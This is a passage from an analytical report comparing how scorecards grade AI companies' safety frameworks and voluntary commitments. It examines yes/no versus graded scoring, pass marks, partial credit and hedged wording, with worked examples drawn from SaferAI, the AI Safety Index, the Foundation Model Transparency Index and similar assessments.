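The rubric also has 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete and help a grader choose a single letter for each criterion. One indicator for credibility is whether the framework clearly explains how its parts, such as the thresholds, tests and safeguards, would keep risks acceptable.

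Each level description covers how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. At B, only minor areas need improvement and the effort appears to match the stakes. At D, the framework partly satisfies the criterion, major areas need improvement, and the effort doesn't match the stakes. At E, the weaknesses are serious enough to cast doubt on the whole framework.

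Credibility is a much more demanding criterion than any on SaferAI's checklists, because a grader has to judge whether the framework would work. Copying the best current practice may not be enough for an A. Alaga and colleagues say an ideal framework might rule out training any frontier model until someone could formally verify that it was safe. Compliance is just as hard to grade, because the grader has to predict what the company will do. SaferAI avoids both questions, which makes its scores easier to check but leaves out much of what readers want to know.

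Alaga and colleagues list six limitations of their rubric:

1. It doesn't specify which commitments would be desirable, so a poor grade may not tell a company what to change.
2. Many of the criteria are difficult to measure objectively, which could make grades inconsistent.
3. Grading takes a lot of judgement, so few people may be able to do it credibly.
4. The criteria are unlikely to be exhaustive.
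5. Graders may find it difficult to tell the six levels apart.
6. All the criteria have the same weight, although they are probably not equally important.

The level descriptions illustrate the fifth limitation. A company's effort "appears commensurate with the stakes" at B and is "just short of commensurate" at C, and two careful people could easily disagree about which description fits. As one remedy, the paper proposes a Delphi study, in which graders submit grades, discuss their reasons at a workshop and may then change their grades.

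Alaga and colleagues illustrated the rubric with made-up grades and did not apply it to real companies. Stelling and colleagues wrote narrower criteria partly because a criterion such as robustness leaves open which practices would satisfy it. They expect that a framework that scores high on their 65 criteria would also do well on broader rubrics like Alaga and colleagues'. That seems plausible for transparency and external scrutiny, but much less so for compliance, since a detailed document is weak evidence that a company will stick to it.

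### Grades from a panel of experts

The AI Safety Index also uses letters, but experts grade whole areas of a company's conduct. The fourth edition (July 2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Two new indicators cover military use of AI and how companies respond to serious safety incidents.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on every indicator, up to 3 June 2026. They used company documents, benchmark results, press reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. They then gave this evidence to seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Each graded the domains that matched their expertise.

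Each expert reads the evidence for a domain and gives each company a single letter grade for it, rather than scoring the indicators one by one. The grading scale has absolute standards but no fixed weights for the indicators. In the governance domain, for example, Meta got a D+. Its whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality, but the company was also enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. One expert may give more weight to the policy and another to the enforcement.

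The institute then converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domains to get an overall score. The Future of Life Institute published these results:

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
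| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
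| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, was the weakest domain. No company scored above a D+ in it.

The overall letters appear to be rounded down. On this scale a B- is worth 2.7 and a C+ is worth 2.3, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition (winter 2025), and its fall to a C may reflect a very small change in its average. The numerical averages are a better guide than the letters when two grades are close.

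For the safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied, but the panel decides the grades. The panel can therefore consider factors that SaferAI's method excludes. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published safety framework, so SaferAI would have had nothing to score. The panel gave both a D-, which the institute says largely reflects Chinese regulation and not the companies' own leadership on safety. DeepSeek, which operates under the same regulation and also has no framework, got an F.

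The Seoul commitments appear by name in only one of the 37 indicators, which is among the ten on information sharing. If an expert weighted those ten equally, that indicator would make up a sixtieth of the overall score. The index covers the content of the commitments mainly in other domains. In risk assessment, for instance, the experts grade the tests companies have carried out rather than those they have promised. The index therefore comes closer to measuring conduct than SaferAI's study does, but its overall grade also reflects documents, benchmark results and political positions, so a C does not show how well a company has kept its promises.

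### What the levels add

The main argument for graded scoring is that it separates weak efforts from strong ones. One of SaferAI's criteria is whether the company has an executive specifically responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75% because it documents a similar position in detail. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft scored 25% because they mention a related role without describing it properly, and the median company scored 0%. A yes/no indicator would have to group those three companies with either Anthropic or the companies that scored 0%.

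A yes/no scorer could recover this information by splitting the criterion into one indicator for mentioning such a role and another for describing its powers. A maturity scale is close to a series of yes/no questions ordered by difficulty. But splitting 65 criteria this way would produce hundreds of indicators, each needing its own test.

The other argument is that levels show a company its next step. To move up from 25%, Cohere would need to describe the role in a structured way. But the general level descriptions are too vague to help much with this, so most of the practical value comes from the checklists and SaferAI's suggestions for each score. A letter grade for a whole domain is even less informative, but the Future of Life Institute compensates with separate recommendations, such as that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group and that Google DeepMind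 appoint an executive risk officer.

Levels can also show smaller changes over time. A company that expands a bare mention into a partial plan moves from 10% to 25% on SaferAI's scale, but it may still fail a yes/no test. A company can also delete half the detail from a commitment and still pass a yes/no test. Stelling and colleagues plan to keep their method fixed so that readers can follow such changes between versions of a framework. Readers can't compare these scores with those in the October 2024 edition, which used a different scale and a wider set of documents.

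## What happens to a company that does part of what it promised?

How a scorer treats partial compliance can decide which of two companies comes out ahead. Suppose there are ten indicators that count equally. Company P has half-fulfilled all ten, while Company Q has fully met four and ignored the other six. Q leads 4 to 0 if only full compliance earns a point, but P leads 5 to 4 if a half-fulfilled indicator earns half a point.

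| Scoring rule | Company P | Company Q |
|---|---|---|
| Graded: credit in proportion to what the company has done | 50% | 40% |
| Yes/no with a strict pass mark: only full compliance counts | 0% | 40% |
| Yes/no with a lenient pass mark: half is enough | 100% | 40% |

Each company's behavior is the same in every row, and only the pass mark changes. Q always scores 40% because it has done either everything or nothing on each indicator. P has done half of what it promised on each indicator, so it scores 100% if half is enough to pass and 0% if it isn't.

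Suppose a company has fulfilled indicator *i* to a degree *f*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and the pass mark is *t*. A yes/no scorer gives *x*ᵢ = 1 if *f*ᵢ is at least *t*, and *x*ᵢ = 0 otherwise. The total depends only on how many indicators reach *t*, not on how far each is above or below it.

Scorers usually write a separate test for each indicator, and some tests are stricter than others. P gains 10 percentage points for each test it can pass with half-fulfilment. It scores higher than Q if there are five or more such tests among the ten, and lower if there are three or fewer. Readers can only find out how many there are by reading every test.

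Wang and colleagues used both strict and lenient tests in the White House study. To pass on red-teaming coverage, a company had to have tested for every risk listed in the commitment, from chemical and biological weapons to societal harm. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed. On protecting children, where the White House text gave no standard, the scorers gave the point for constructive steps that met a minimum, even if the company also did things that worked against that goal. Meta passed because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

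Scorers can also change what earns a point between editions. The earlier transparency indices gave a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities" of a model. The team later decided that descriptions as broad as "text generation" weren't useful, so *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* requires a company to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. A company that published the same broad description in both years could drop from 1 to 0 without becoming any less open. The team made other tests easier, for instance by asking for the five largest sources of a type of data instead of every source.

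### Who has an executive risk officer?

SaferAI's scores for having an executive risk officer show how much the pass mark can matter. Anthropic got 75%, Cohere, G42 and Microsoft each got 25%, and the other eight companies got 0%. Stelling and colleagues didn't convert these scores into yes or no, but four companies would get a yes if the pass mark were 25%, and only Anthropic would if it were 50%.

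| Pass mark | Companies that pass |
|---|---|
| 10% or 25% | Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Microsoft |
| 50% or 75% | Anthropic |
| 90% or 100% | None |

A journalist could therefore cite the same scores to report that a third of the companies have a risk officer, that one company does, or that none do.

The reasons for the scores help in choosing a pass mark. Cohere's chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist. G42 mentions several roles that resemble a risk officer's. Microsoft has a Chief Responsible AI Officer but doesn't clearly define the job. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to train or release models and oversees how the company carries out its framework. A pass mark of 50% seems to fit the question best, since a chief scientist with an extra duty isn't a dedicated risk officer. But someone who thinks a risk officer should challenge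 decisions rather than make them might fail Anthropic too, because SaferAI couldn't tell which its officer does.

Moving the pass mark changes the results only if some companies score between the old mark and the new one. Raising it from 25% to 50% cuts the number of companies that pass on the risk officer indicator from four to one. The same change has no effect on the indicator for having a protocol to decide whether a model may go ahead, because ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or more and the other two, xAI and Cohere, scored 10%.

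The pass mark can also reverse a ranking. The criterion on risk officers is one of six about who advises and challenges a company's management. Anthropic and OpenAI have very different patterns of scores across these six.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% |
| Committee that advises management | 10% | 90% |
| System for tracking risks | 50% | 75% |
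| People who challenge management's decisions | 25% | 50% |
| Risk reports to senior management and the board | 75% | 75% |
| Central risk department | 0% | 0% |
| **Criteria passed at a pass mark of 10%** | **5** | **4** |
| **Criteria passed at a pass mark of 25%** | **4** | **4** |
| **Criteria passed at a pass mark of 50%** | **3** | **4** |
| **Criteria passed at a pass mark of 75%** | **2** | **3** |
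| **Average, ignoring SaferAI's weights** | **39%** | **48%** |

Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI if any mention of a criterion counts as meeting it. The two tie when the threshold is 25%, and OpenAI scores higher at 50% and 75%. Anthropic addresses more of the criteria at least slightly, while OpenAI tends to meet the ones it covers more fully.

### What does a company gain by improving?

Under yes/no scoring, a company gains a point when it reaches the pass mark and nothing for any improvement before or after that. The easiest way to raise its score is to work on the indicators where it falls just short. It has no scoring incentive to go beyond the minimum where it already passes, or to start on indicators where it is far behind unless it can reach the mark.

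Company Q could exploit this. Suppose each bit of progress takes the same effort on every indicator and half-fulfilment is enough to pass. Q could cut its four complete practices down to half and use the saved effort to bring four of the six ignored ones up to half. It would then pass eight indicators instead of four, raising its score from 40% to 80%. Under graded scoring it would stay at 40%, since it is doing the same amount overall.

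Yes/no scoring can also miss a practice getting weaker. One version of Google DeepMind's framework listed the information the company would use to monitor released models, including attempts at misuse and the results of further testing. In the next version, the company promised only "post-market monitoring", and Stelling and colleagues lowered its score for checking whether safeguards still work. A yes/no scorer who asked only whether the company monitors its models after release would have given both versions a 1.

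Graded scoring gives credit for each step, so a company that is far behind still has a reason to begin. But a very good score on one criterion can make up for having nothing on another. In the table above, OpenAI scores 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, a committee that reviews test results and advises the company's leaders. That score contributes 15 of the 48 points in OpenAI's average, so the average doesn't reveal that the company has no risk officer. A yes/no total also lets a pass on one item offset a failure on another, but an outstanding committee earns no more credit than one that just passes.

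SaferAI's scale also has pass marks between levels. A company that improves a practice but remains at 25% gains nothing until it reaches 50%. But the largest step is worth 25 points, whereas crossing a yes/no pass mark is worth the full 100, so narrowly passing or missing a mark affects the score less on SaferAI's scale.

Whether a company deserves partial credit depends on the practice. Testing two models out of four is probably worth about half as much as testing all four. A whistleblowing channel is different, because employees may not dare to use it unless the company promises not to retaliate. SaferAI gave OpenAI 25% for a whistleblower policy without such a promise. There is a good case for giving it 0, as a strict scorer would.

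### What did companies do when they saw draft scores?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* offers some evidence of how companies respond to yes/no scores. It reports that after seeing their draft scores in 2025, the thirteen companies clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, with 19 points.

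On average, companies updated about two indicators for every point they gained. Some updates presumably fell short of the pass mark, and others may have been to indicators the company had already passed.

The previous edition had a similar gap. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that companies had, on average, released new information on 16.6 indicators, which raised their scores by 14.2 points. An indicator is worth at most one point, so the average company gained nothing for its new information on at least two indicators.

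These companies responded to yes/no scores, but this doesn't show that yes/no scoring works better than graded scoring, because nobody sent a graded draft to a comparable group of companies. The companies also received a written reason for every score and could discuss it with the team by email or video call. A team using graded scores could offer both, and the reasons may have mattered more than the zeros. A few of the changes in 2025 happened only because the team made its own criteria more consistent across companies. Where a company did supply something new, it may just have explained an existing practice more clearly.

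Companies also respond very differently to the same kind of scoring. The team used the same 100 indicators and pass marks in its first two editions, but from the first to the second, AI21 Labs rose by 50 points and OpenAI by one. The format can't explain that difference, which probably has more to do with how willing each company was to disclose. Bommasani and colleagues warn that it is "notoriously difficult" to say why companies change, since they rarely give their reasons and several pressures usually act at once.

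A fair way to compare the two formats would be to randomly assign companies to receive either a yes/no draft or a graded one, with equally detailed reasons, and then see what each group changed. But with only about a dozen companies, one or two very keen ones could decide the result.

### Splitting an indicator

The simplest way to give partial credit is to split a broad indicator into smaller yes/no ones, so that a company can pass some and fail others. The company's score then depends on how the scorer divides the indicator.

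In the earlier example, a company brings in outside experts for only one of its three new models, and only to test for cyberattack skills. Suppose the experts should also have tested for help with biological weapons and for escape from human control. The four sets of indicators below all describe this conduct.

| Indicators | Passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts test at least one model | 1 of 1 | 100% |
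| Outside experts test this model (one indicator per model) | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Outside experts test this model for this risk (one indicator per model and risk) | 1 of 9 | 11% |
| Outside experts test every model for every risk | 0 of 1 | 0% |

Splitting makes each pass mark matter less, but the scorer still has to set one for each part. In the second row, the scorer still accepts a test for one risk as enough. Even for the last detail, someone has to decide whether two days of testing count as a test.

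Splitting an indicator also gives its topic more weight, as happened by accident with public reporting in the White House study. The 2025 index's team, for instance, replaced one indicator on data sources with two, one on the languages in the training data and one on its subject areas. To add detail without adding weight, a scorer can divide the original point among the parts, so that each of three parts is worth a third of a point.

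### Yes, partial or no

A scorer can also keep the indicator whole and add a middle answer. Ranking Digital Rights, an initiative that scores technology and telecommunications companies on freedom of expression and privacy, does this in its index. It first splits each indicator into smaller questions, which it calls elements. For each element, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 Research Process*, a company gets one of five results:

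| Result | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The company's disclosure meets the requirement | 100 |
| Partial | It meets only some aspects, or isn't comprehensive enough | 50 |
| No | The company discloses something, but specifically not what the element asks for | 0 |
| No disclosure found | Researchers found nothing on the company's website that answers the question | 0 |
| Not applicable | The element doesn't apply to the company or service | Left out of the average |

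The two kinds of zero have the same effect on the score, but a reader can see whether the researchers found an inadequate answer or no answer. Leaving out elements that don't apply also avoids the unearned points that Wang and colleagues gave to companies without audio or image models.

With a middle answer, the scorer has to set two pass marks instead of one, the first between no and partial and the second between partial and yes. These rules, applied to SaferAI's findings on risk officers, would probably give Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 50 points each, twice what SaferAI gave them. Anthropic's risk officer has an unclear position, so a lenient scorer would give the company 100 and a strict one would give it 50, the same as the other three.

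The middle answer can also give weak efforts too much credit. A company that did just enough to earn a "partial" on all ten indicators in the first example would score 50% and beat Q, which fully met four. Splitting the indicators first reduces this problem, because a company that partly meets a narrow indicator has less left to do.

Ranking Digital Rights let companies comment on their preliminary results, but it considered changing a score, such as from partial to yes, only if the company pointed to public documents that supported the change. It treated any other feedback as possible context for its written report.

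Partial credit doesn't seem to have made the index ineffective. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of its 2018 edition by Kogen, who read internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had a clear influence. Like the companies' responses to the transparency index, this evidence covers one scoring format and doesn't compare it with another.

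### Building levels out of yes/no tests

A scorer can turn any maturity scale into a series of yes/no tests if a company can pass each test only if it has passed all the earlier ones. The company's level is then the number of tests it passes.

For example, SaferAI's seven-level scale for having a risk officer can become six yes/no questions, one for each step from a level to the next. If a yes earns the difference in points between those two levels, the total matches SaferAI's original score.

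| Question | Points for a yes | Anthropic | Cohere, G42 and Microsoft | The other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reach 10%? | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it reach 25%? | 15 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it reach 50%? | 25 | Yes | No | No |
| Does it reach 75%? | 25 | Yes | No | No |
| Does it reach 90%? | 15 | No | No | No |
| Does it reach 100%? | 10 | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **100** | **75** | **25** | **0** |

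The six answers and the level can each be worked out from the other, so the two forms contain the same information.

The same reasoning explains the results for P and Q. The graded score is the average of the yes/no scores at every possible pass mark from 0 to 100%. P scores 100% at every pass mark up to half and 0% above that, which averages 50%. Q scores 40% at every pass mark, so its average is also 40%. A graded scorer uses many pass marks instead of choosing one, but still has to choose how much weight to give each. If the six questions counted equally, Anthropic would score 67% instead of 75%, and Cohere, G42 and Microsoft would score 33% instead of 25%. The order would be the same, but the gap would shrink from 50 points to 33.

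Two yes/no tests can give more information than a single level on a maturity scale when a company can pass either test without the other. Suppose a scorer asks whether managing AI risk is an executive's main job, and whether the company gives that executive authority over risk. On a plausible reading, Microsoft passes only the first, because it has the dedicated role but doesn't clearly define the responsibilities. Cohere passes only the second, because it gives the authority to its chief scientist. Two yes/no indicators would show which part each company is missing, while SaferAI's scale gives both 25%.

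To turn those two tests into levels, the scorer would have to put one first. Microsoft would reach the first level and Cohere would stay at zero if the dedicated role came first, but Cohere would be ahead if authority did. The scorer couldn't determine the order from the companies' documents and would have to judge which half of the job matters more.

The methods therefore differ mainly in how many cutoffs each test has and who decides where they go. A yes/no indicator has one cutoff, Ranking Digital Rights' elements have two, and SaferAI's criteria have six. Readers can see and dispute each cutoff in Wang and colleagues' 30 written tests. SaferAI has 390 cutoffs across its 65 criteria but uses the same general descriptions for every criterion, so its scorers have to decide case by case what, for example, an "important gap" means for a risk officer. The unclear cutoff between 25% and 50%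 determines whether four companies count as having a risk officer or only one does.

But publishing levels lets readers set their own pass mark, so someone who finds 25% too lenient can recount at 75%. Readers can't do that when they see only a 0. In 2024, the transparency index's team partly made up for this, without changing any scores, by noting in each company's published report where the company had disclosed something useful but not enough to earn the point.

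## What happens when the wording is vague?

Scoring is harder when either the commitment or the company's safety framework is vague. If a government secures a vague commitment, such as the White House's "protecting children", the scorer has to invent a test for it. If a company's framework is vague, the scorer may have a clear test but can't tell what the company has promised to do. Wang and colleagues mainly faced vague commitments, while Stelling and colleagues mainly faced vague documents.

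### When the commitment is vague

Wang and colleagues took four indicators from the seventh White House commitment, including "protecting children", and call all four exceptionally broad and difficult to judge. For example, a company could protect children by stopping its models from generating sexual abuse material or by monitoring how young children use its chatbot. The White House didn't specify which of these different measures it wanted.

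Meta passed this test despite the encryption on its platforms, because the scorers credited constructive steps and ignored contradictory conduct. Wang and colleagues explain that a minimum standard was the most they could defend without clarification from the White House, and that ignoring contradictory conduct let them apply one baseline to every company.

The argument for a single baseline is fairly convincing. The scorers used only what companies had published, so deducting points for contradictory conduct would often have penalised the companies that were more open about it. It is also unclear whether encryption belongs in this assessment, because the commitment concerns risks from AI systems, while Meta's encryption protects people's messages. Encryption also serves privacy, which the companies promised to advance in the same sentence. A scorer who took away Meta's point for children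 might have to credit the encryption under privacy, and the White House gave no guidance on how to weigh the two.

The scorers didn't apply a minimum standard to every vague clause, which weakens the argument for one. They were much stricter about trust and safety teams, and stricter still about the eighth commitment's clause on public understanding.

| What companies promised | What the scorers' written test requires | Companies that passed, out of 16 |
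|---|---|---|
| "protecting children" | Partnerships against child sexual abuse material, and AI services or tools that reduce the risk of misuse | 11 |
| "empowering trust and safety teams" | A named team with enough resources and authority | 2 |
| "helping citizens understand" AI | A lasting educational initiative that covers AI's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact | 0 |

Microsoft failed the test on public understanding because its series with the comedian Trevor Noah about how AI could address global problems was a one-off. Anthropic failed because its project to involve 1,000 Americans in drafting principles for an AI system gathered opinions without teaching people about the technology. The scorers would probably have counted both projects as constructive steps if they had judged them the way they judged efforts to protect children.

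The wording justifies some of this difference. "Empowering" a team suggests giving it power, so it makes sense to look for authority. The clause on public understanding lists the four subjects to cover. But reading "protecting children" just as literally would require evidence that children were safer, which the scorers didn't ask for.

The scorers also seem to have applied the test for protecting children loosely, accepting either half of it. Adobe passed for its policy and detection tools, with no partnership mentioned, while Microsoft and Stability AI passed for partnerships alone. The test names Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the two partners that earned Meta its point, as examples of suitable partners. Since the scorers refined their criteria as they went along, they may have based this one partly on what companies were already doing, which would make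 it easy to pass.

Microsoft had a responsible AI council but failed the indicator on trust and safety teams because the scorers found no evidence that it had empowered its team. If they had applied a more lenient test and accepted the council as a constructive step, Microsoft would have passed 23 indicators instead of 22 and tied with Google for third place.

Wang and colleagues question whether commitments this broad are meaningful. They advise specifying what counts as sufficient evidence, which for red-teaming could mean stating how much internal and external testing a government wants. The government could put these details in an appendix to keep the main text readable for the public.

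The White House adopted some of their other advice in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations to suit their platforms. More precise wording in 2023 would have spared the scorers a lot of guesswork. But it would have settled the encryption question only if the White House had taken a position, and some companies might then have refused to sign.

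### When the company's document is vague

Stelling and colleagues score "we may consider" below "we will" because of what a safety framework is for. A company is supposed to set out its practices before a risk materialises, so that its staff, regulators and the public can examine them. Wording that leaves the company free not to act gives them less to examine.

The study gives no fixed deduction for a hedge. These are some of the phrases it quotes, with the scores the companies received on the relevant criteria:

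| Criterion | Company | Wording in its framework | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information with governments and other companies | Anthropic | Will "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs stronger protections | 90% |
| | Google DeepMind | Aims to inform "appropriate government authorities" | 50% |
| Using external auditors | G42 | "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework" | 90% |
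| Outside review of how it monitors safeguards | G42 | Expert advice "as deemed appropriate" | 25% |
| Checking whether safeguards still work | Google DeepMind | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" | 50% |
| | Meta | "We will update our Framework based on these observations" | 50% |

Anthropic's firmer wording on sharing information scored well above Google DeepMind's. G42 also scored much higher for its annual audits than for its optional expert advice, although these were scored on different criteria. But on checking safeguards, Google DeepMind's "may" scored as high as Meta's "will". Google DeepMind's clarity may have made up for its weaker verb. Stelling and colleagues describe its passage as the most explicit on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

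Changes to a single company's framework give a better idea of how much a hedge lowers a score. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately", but by August the wording was only "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's score for its post-incident procedures to 50%, and the only reason they list is the new discretionary language. The next level up on SaferAI's scale is 75%, so the hedging must have lowered the score by at least 25 points.

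Google DeepMind also weakened its wording. In version 2.0 of its framework, the safety case "will be updated", but in version 3.0 it "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company's score for checking safeguards must likewise have dropped by at least 25 points, since it ended at 50%. But DeepMind also removed details of what it would monitor, so the change of verb only partly explains the drop.

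xAI's remaining 50% seems generous. Stelling and colleagues gave it credit for describing its responses in detail, but they also note that every step is discretionary. Half marks for a list of things a company may or may not do is hard to defend if the purpose of the score is to show what it has committed to.

### Why Meta came out ahead of Google DeepMind

SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute also rates Google DeepMind higher than Meta.

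Stelling and colleagues say they score only explicit commitments in the frameworks, while the other schemes also count evidence such as safety research and model cards. In its framework, Meta made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and more detailed ones on monitoring its models after release. Google DeepMind relied more on discretionary phrasing, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

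Both companies scored 50% on the criterion that covers that phrase, so the phrase can't have put Meta ahead there. The criterion makes up 2% of the total, so if Google DeepMind had kept a firmer version and scored 75%, it would have gained half a point overall. Averaging the published scores for the four dimensions puts Meta ahead by only about three quarters of a point, so that gain would have closed most of the gap.

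Undefined terms made a bigger difference. Meta scored 75% for stating how much risk it would tolerate, because it listed "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" for each type of risk. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. This criterion makes up about 2.3% of the total, so the 65-point difference is worth 1.5 points overall, about twice Meta's lead over Google DeepMind.

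Meta's wording on this criterion is also vague. One of its outcomes is "widespread economic damage" from fraud and scams, with no figure for "widespread". By saying it will "strive to prevent" something, Meta also promises only effort, not a result. A stricter scorer might have given Meta 50%, which would have removed most of its lead. Meta did lose points for an undefined term on another criterion, which covers how good its safeguards against misuse have to be. It scored only 10% there because it promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate". Google DeepMind scored 50% on the same criterion.

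A scorer who looks only for "may" and "as appropriate" would miss much of the vagueness in these frameworks. A company that writes "we will keep risk at a moderate level" leaves itself almost complete freedom, because it decides what "moderate" means.

SaferAI's rule on wording can help explain the one-point gap between the two companies, but not the 16-point gap between Meta's scores in the two schemes. That larger gap is more likely due to the schemes' use of different evidence. A company with a fairly detailed framework but little other evidence would score better with SaferAI than with AI Lab Watch. Stelling and colleagues regard the assessments as complementary because they measure different things. That view is reasonable, but it also means that Meta's one-point lead is not evidence that it manages risk better than Google DeepMind.

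### Does a policy with a disclaimer fulfil a commitment?

The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, gave each of the sixteen original Seoul signatories a letter grade in its Seoul Commitment Tracker after the deadline for publishing a framework passed. Each company was graded on the quality of its written commitments and, where there was evidence, on how well it had carried them out. The tracker describes the grades as one person's opinionated view and advises readers not to take them too seriously.

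The highest grade was a B-, which went to Anthropic, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project found that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of the Seoul commitments, including Meta and xAI, although both had published a document that month. The remaining six presumably had, so a yes/no count of components would have given them full marks, but none got more than a B-. One reason may be that the tracker found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

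The tracker treated disclaimers as a particular concern. For its most dangerous models, Meta promised protection against hacking and theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The tracker described Meta's condition as amounting to a promise to act when it was in the company's interest, and questioned whether policies with such disclaimers fulfil a commitment at all. It said that publishing an intention could still be useful, but that companies should label it as one.

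A framework with these disclaimers meets the Seoul deadline for publishing one. But the companies also promised to explain how they would keep risks within their thresholds, and a framework that lets them drop a safeguard when it becomes too expensive doesn't do that. The Seoul text allows signatories to change their approach if they publicly explain why, and to withhold some sensitive information, but it contains no exception for safeguards that are commercially inconvenient or that competitors lack. There is therefore a good case for giving such a framework credit for existing and much less for its content.

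SaferAI read the sentence in Meta's framework more generously. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for specifying how secure a model must be at each level of risk, and quoted the sentence's opening promise to limit access to "a small number of experts". The disclaimer at the end of the sentence probably applies only to the protections against hacking and theft, but a scorer who gave it more weight could justify a lower score.

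### The case for flexible wording

Companies have some good reasons to use vague wording. Nobody knows for certain which safeguards will work on future models, so a company that promises a specific measure now may later be bound to a poor one. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may be appropriate if a framework is mainly meant to help the company learn. They also cite the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk.

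Competition is another reason. The Frontier Model Forum has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is the best defence of Google's disclaimer. But if each company measures itself against the others, one company that lowers its standards gives the rest a reason to lower theirs.

Firm wording also creates legal risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company that fails to notify would violate "we will notify" but probably not "we may notify". The fines therefore give companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues reply that this risk is part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

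The main objection to flexible wording is that outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept its promise. If xAI had failed to notify law enforcement of an incident covered by its February 2025 text, an outsider who found out could have shown that it broke its promise. Under the August text, xAI would keep its promise whether or not it notified the authorities, so the sentence is useless for predicting what xAI will do or judging it afterwards.

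Companies could keep some flexibility without giving up accountability. OpenAI commits to having third parties evaluate its safeguards if it considers this necessary and if "high quality third-party testing is available". Outsiders could investigate whether such testing is available, but they cannot check what OpenAI considers necessary. A better version would commit the company to outside testing unless certain conditions apply, and to publishing its reasons whenever it skips the testing.

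Independent audits are another option, and companies can earn credit for them under some of Stelling and colleagues' criteria even without a firm public commitment. Audits would help most with technical safeguards, where companies can best justify changing their methods often.

### How each method can misjudge a hedge

The companies' wording on checking safeguards shows how the two methods treat "may". Google DeepMind wrote that it may update its safety cases in response to monitoring, while Meta wrote that it will update its framework. The yes/no results below are illustrative, and the last row has SaferAI's actual scores.

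| Test | Google DeepMind ("may") | Meta ("will") |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no: does the company mention making updates in response to monitoring? | 1 | 1 |
| Yes/no: does the company commit to making updates in response to monitoring? | 0 | 1 |
| SaferAI's seven levels | 50% | 50% |

The yes/no result depends on the verb in the test, as it did for the invented sentence about outside experts. Testing for "mention" gives Google DeepMind a full point for something it may never do, while testing for "commit" gives it a zero, the same score as a company that has never considered the subject. Because hedges are common in safety frameworks, the choice of verb could also raise or lower almost every company's score. But readers can see which verb the scorer chose and dispute it.

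Misjudging a hedged commitment changes the score less on a maturity scale than on a yes/no indicator, but companies can get the same middle score for very different reasons. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both scored 50% for defining their safeguards against misuse. Google DeepMind listed measures that it "may include" once a model becomes dangerous enough. Anthropic described its current measures in detail, but gave only broad aims for the next level of protection. The identical scores don't show that Google DeepMind was vague about whether it would act, while Anthropic was vague about what it would do.

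Readers have to consult SaferAI's published reasons to learn why a company scored 50%, because the number alone doesn't show it. Scorers could avoid much of this problem by giving two scores, one for how much detail the company provides and one for how firmly it commits to acting. Google DeepMind would then get some credit for its list of measures and little or none for commitment. Scorers would still have to decide whether "aims to" counts as a commitment, but readers could see that decision in the score.

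## What happens when a document exists but is poor?

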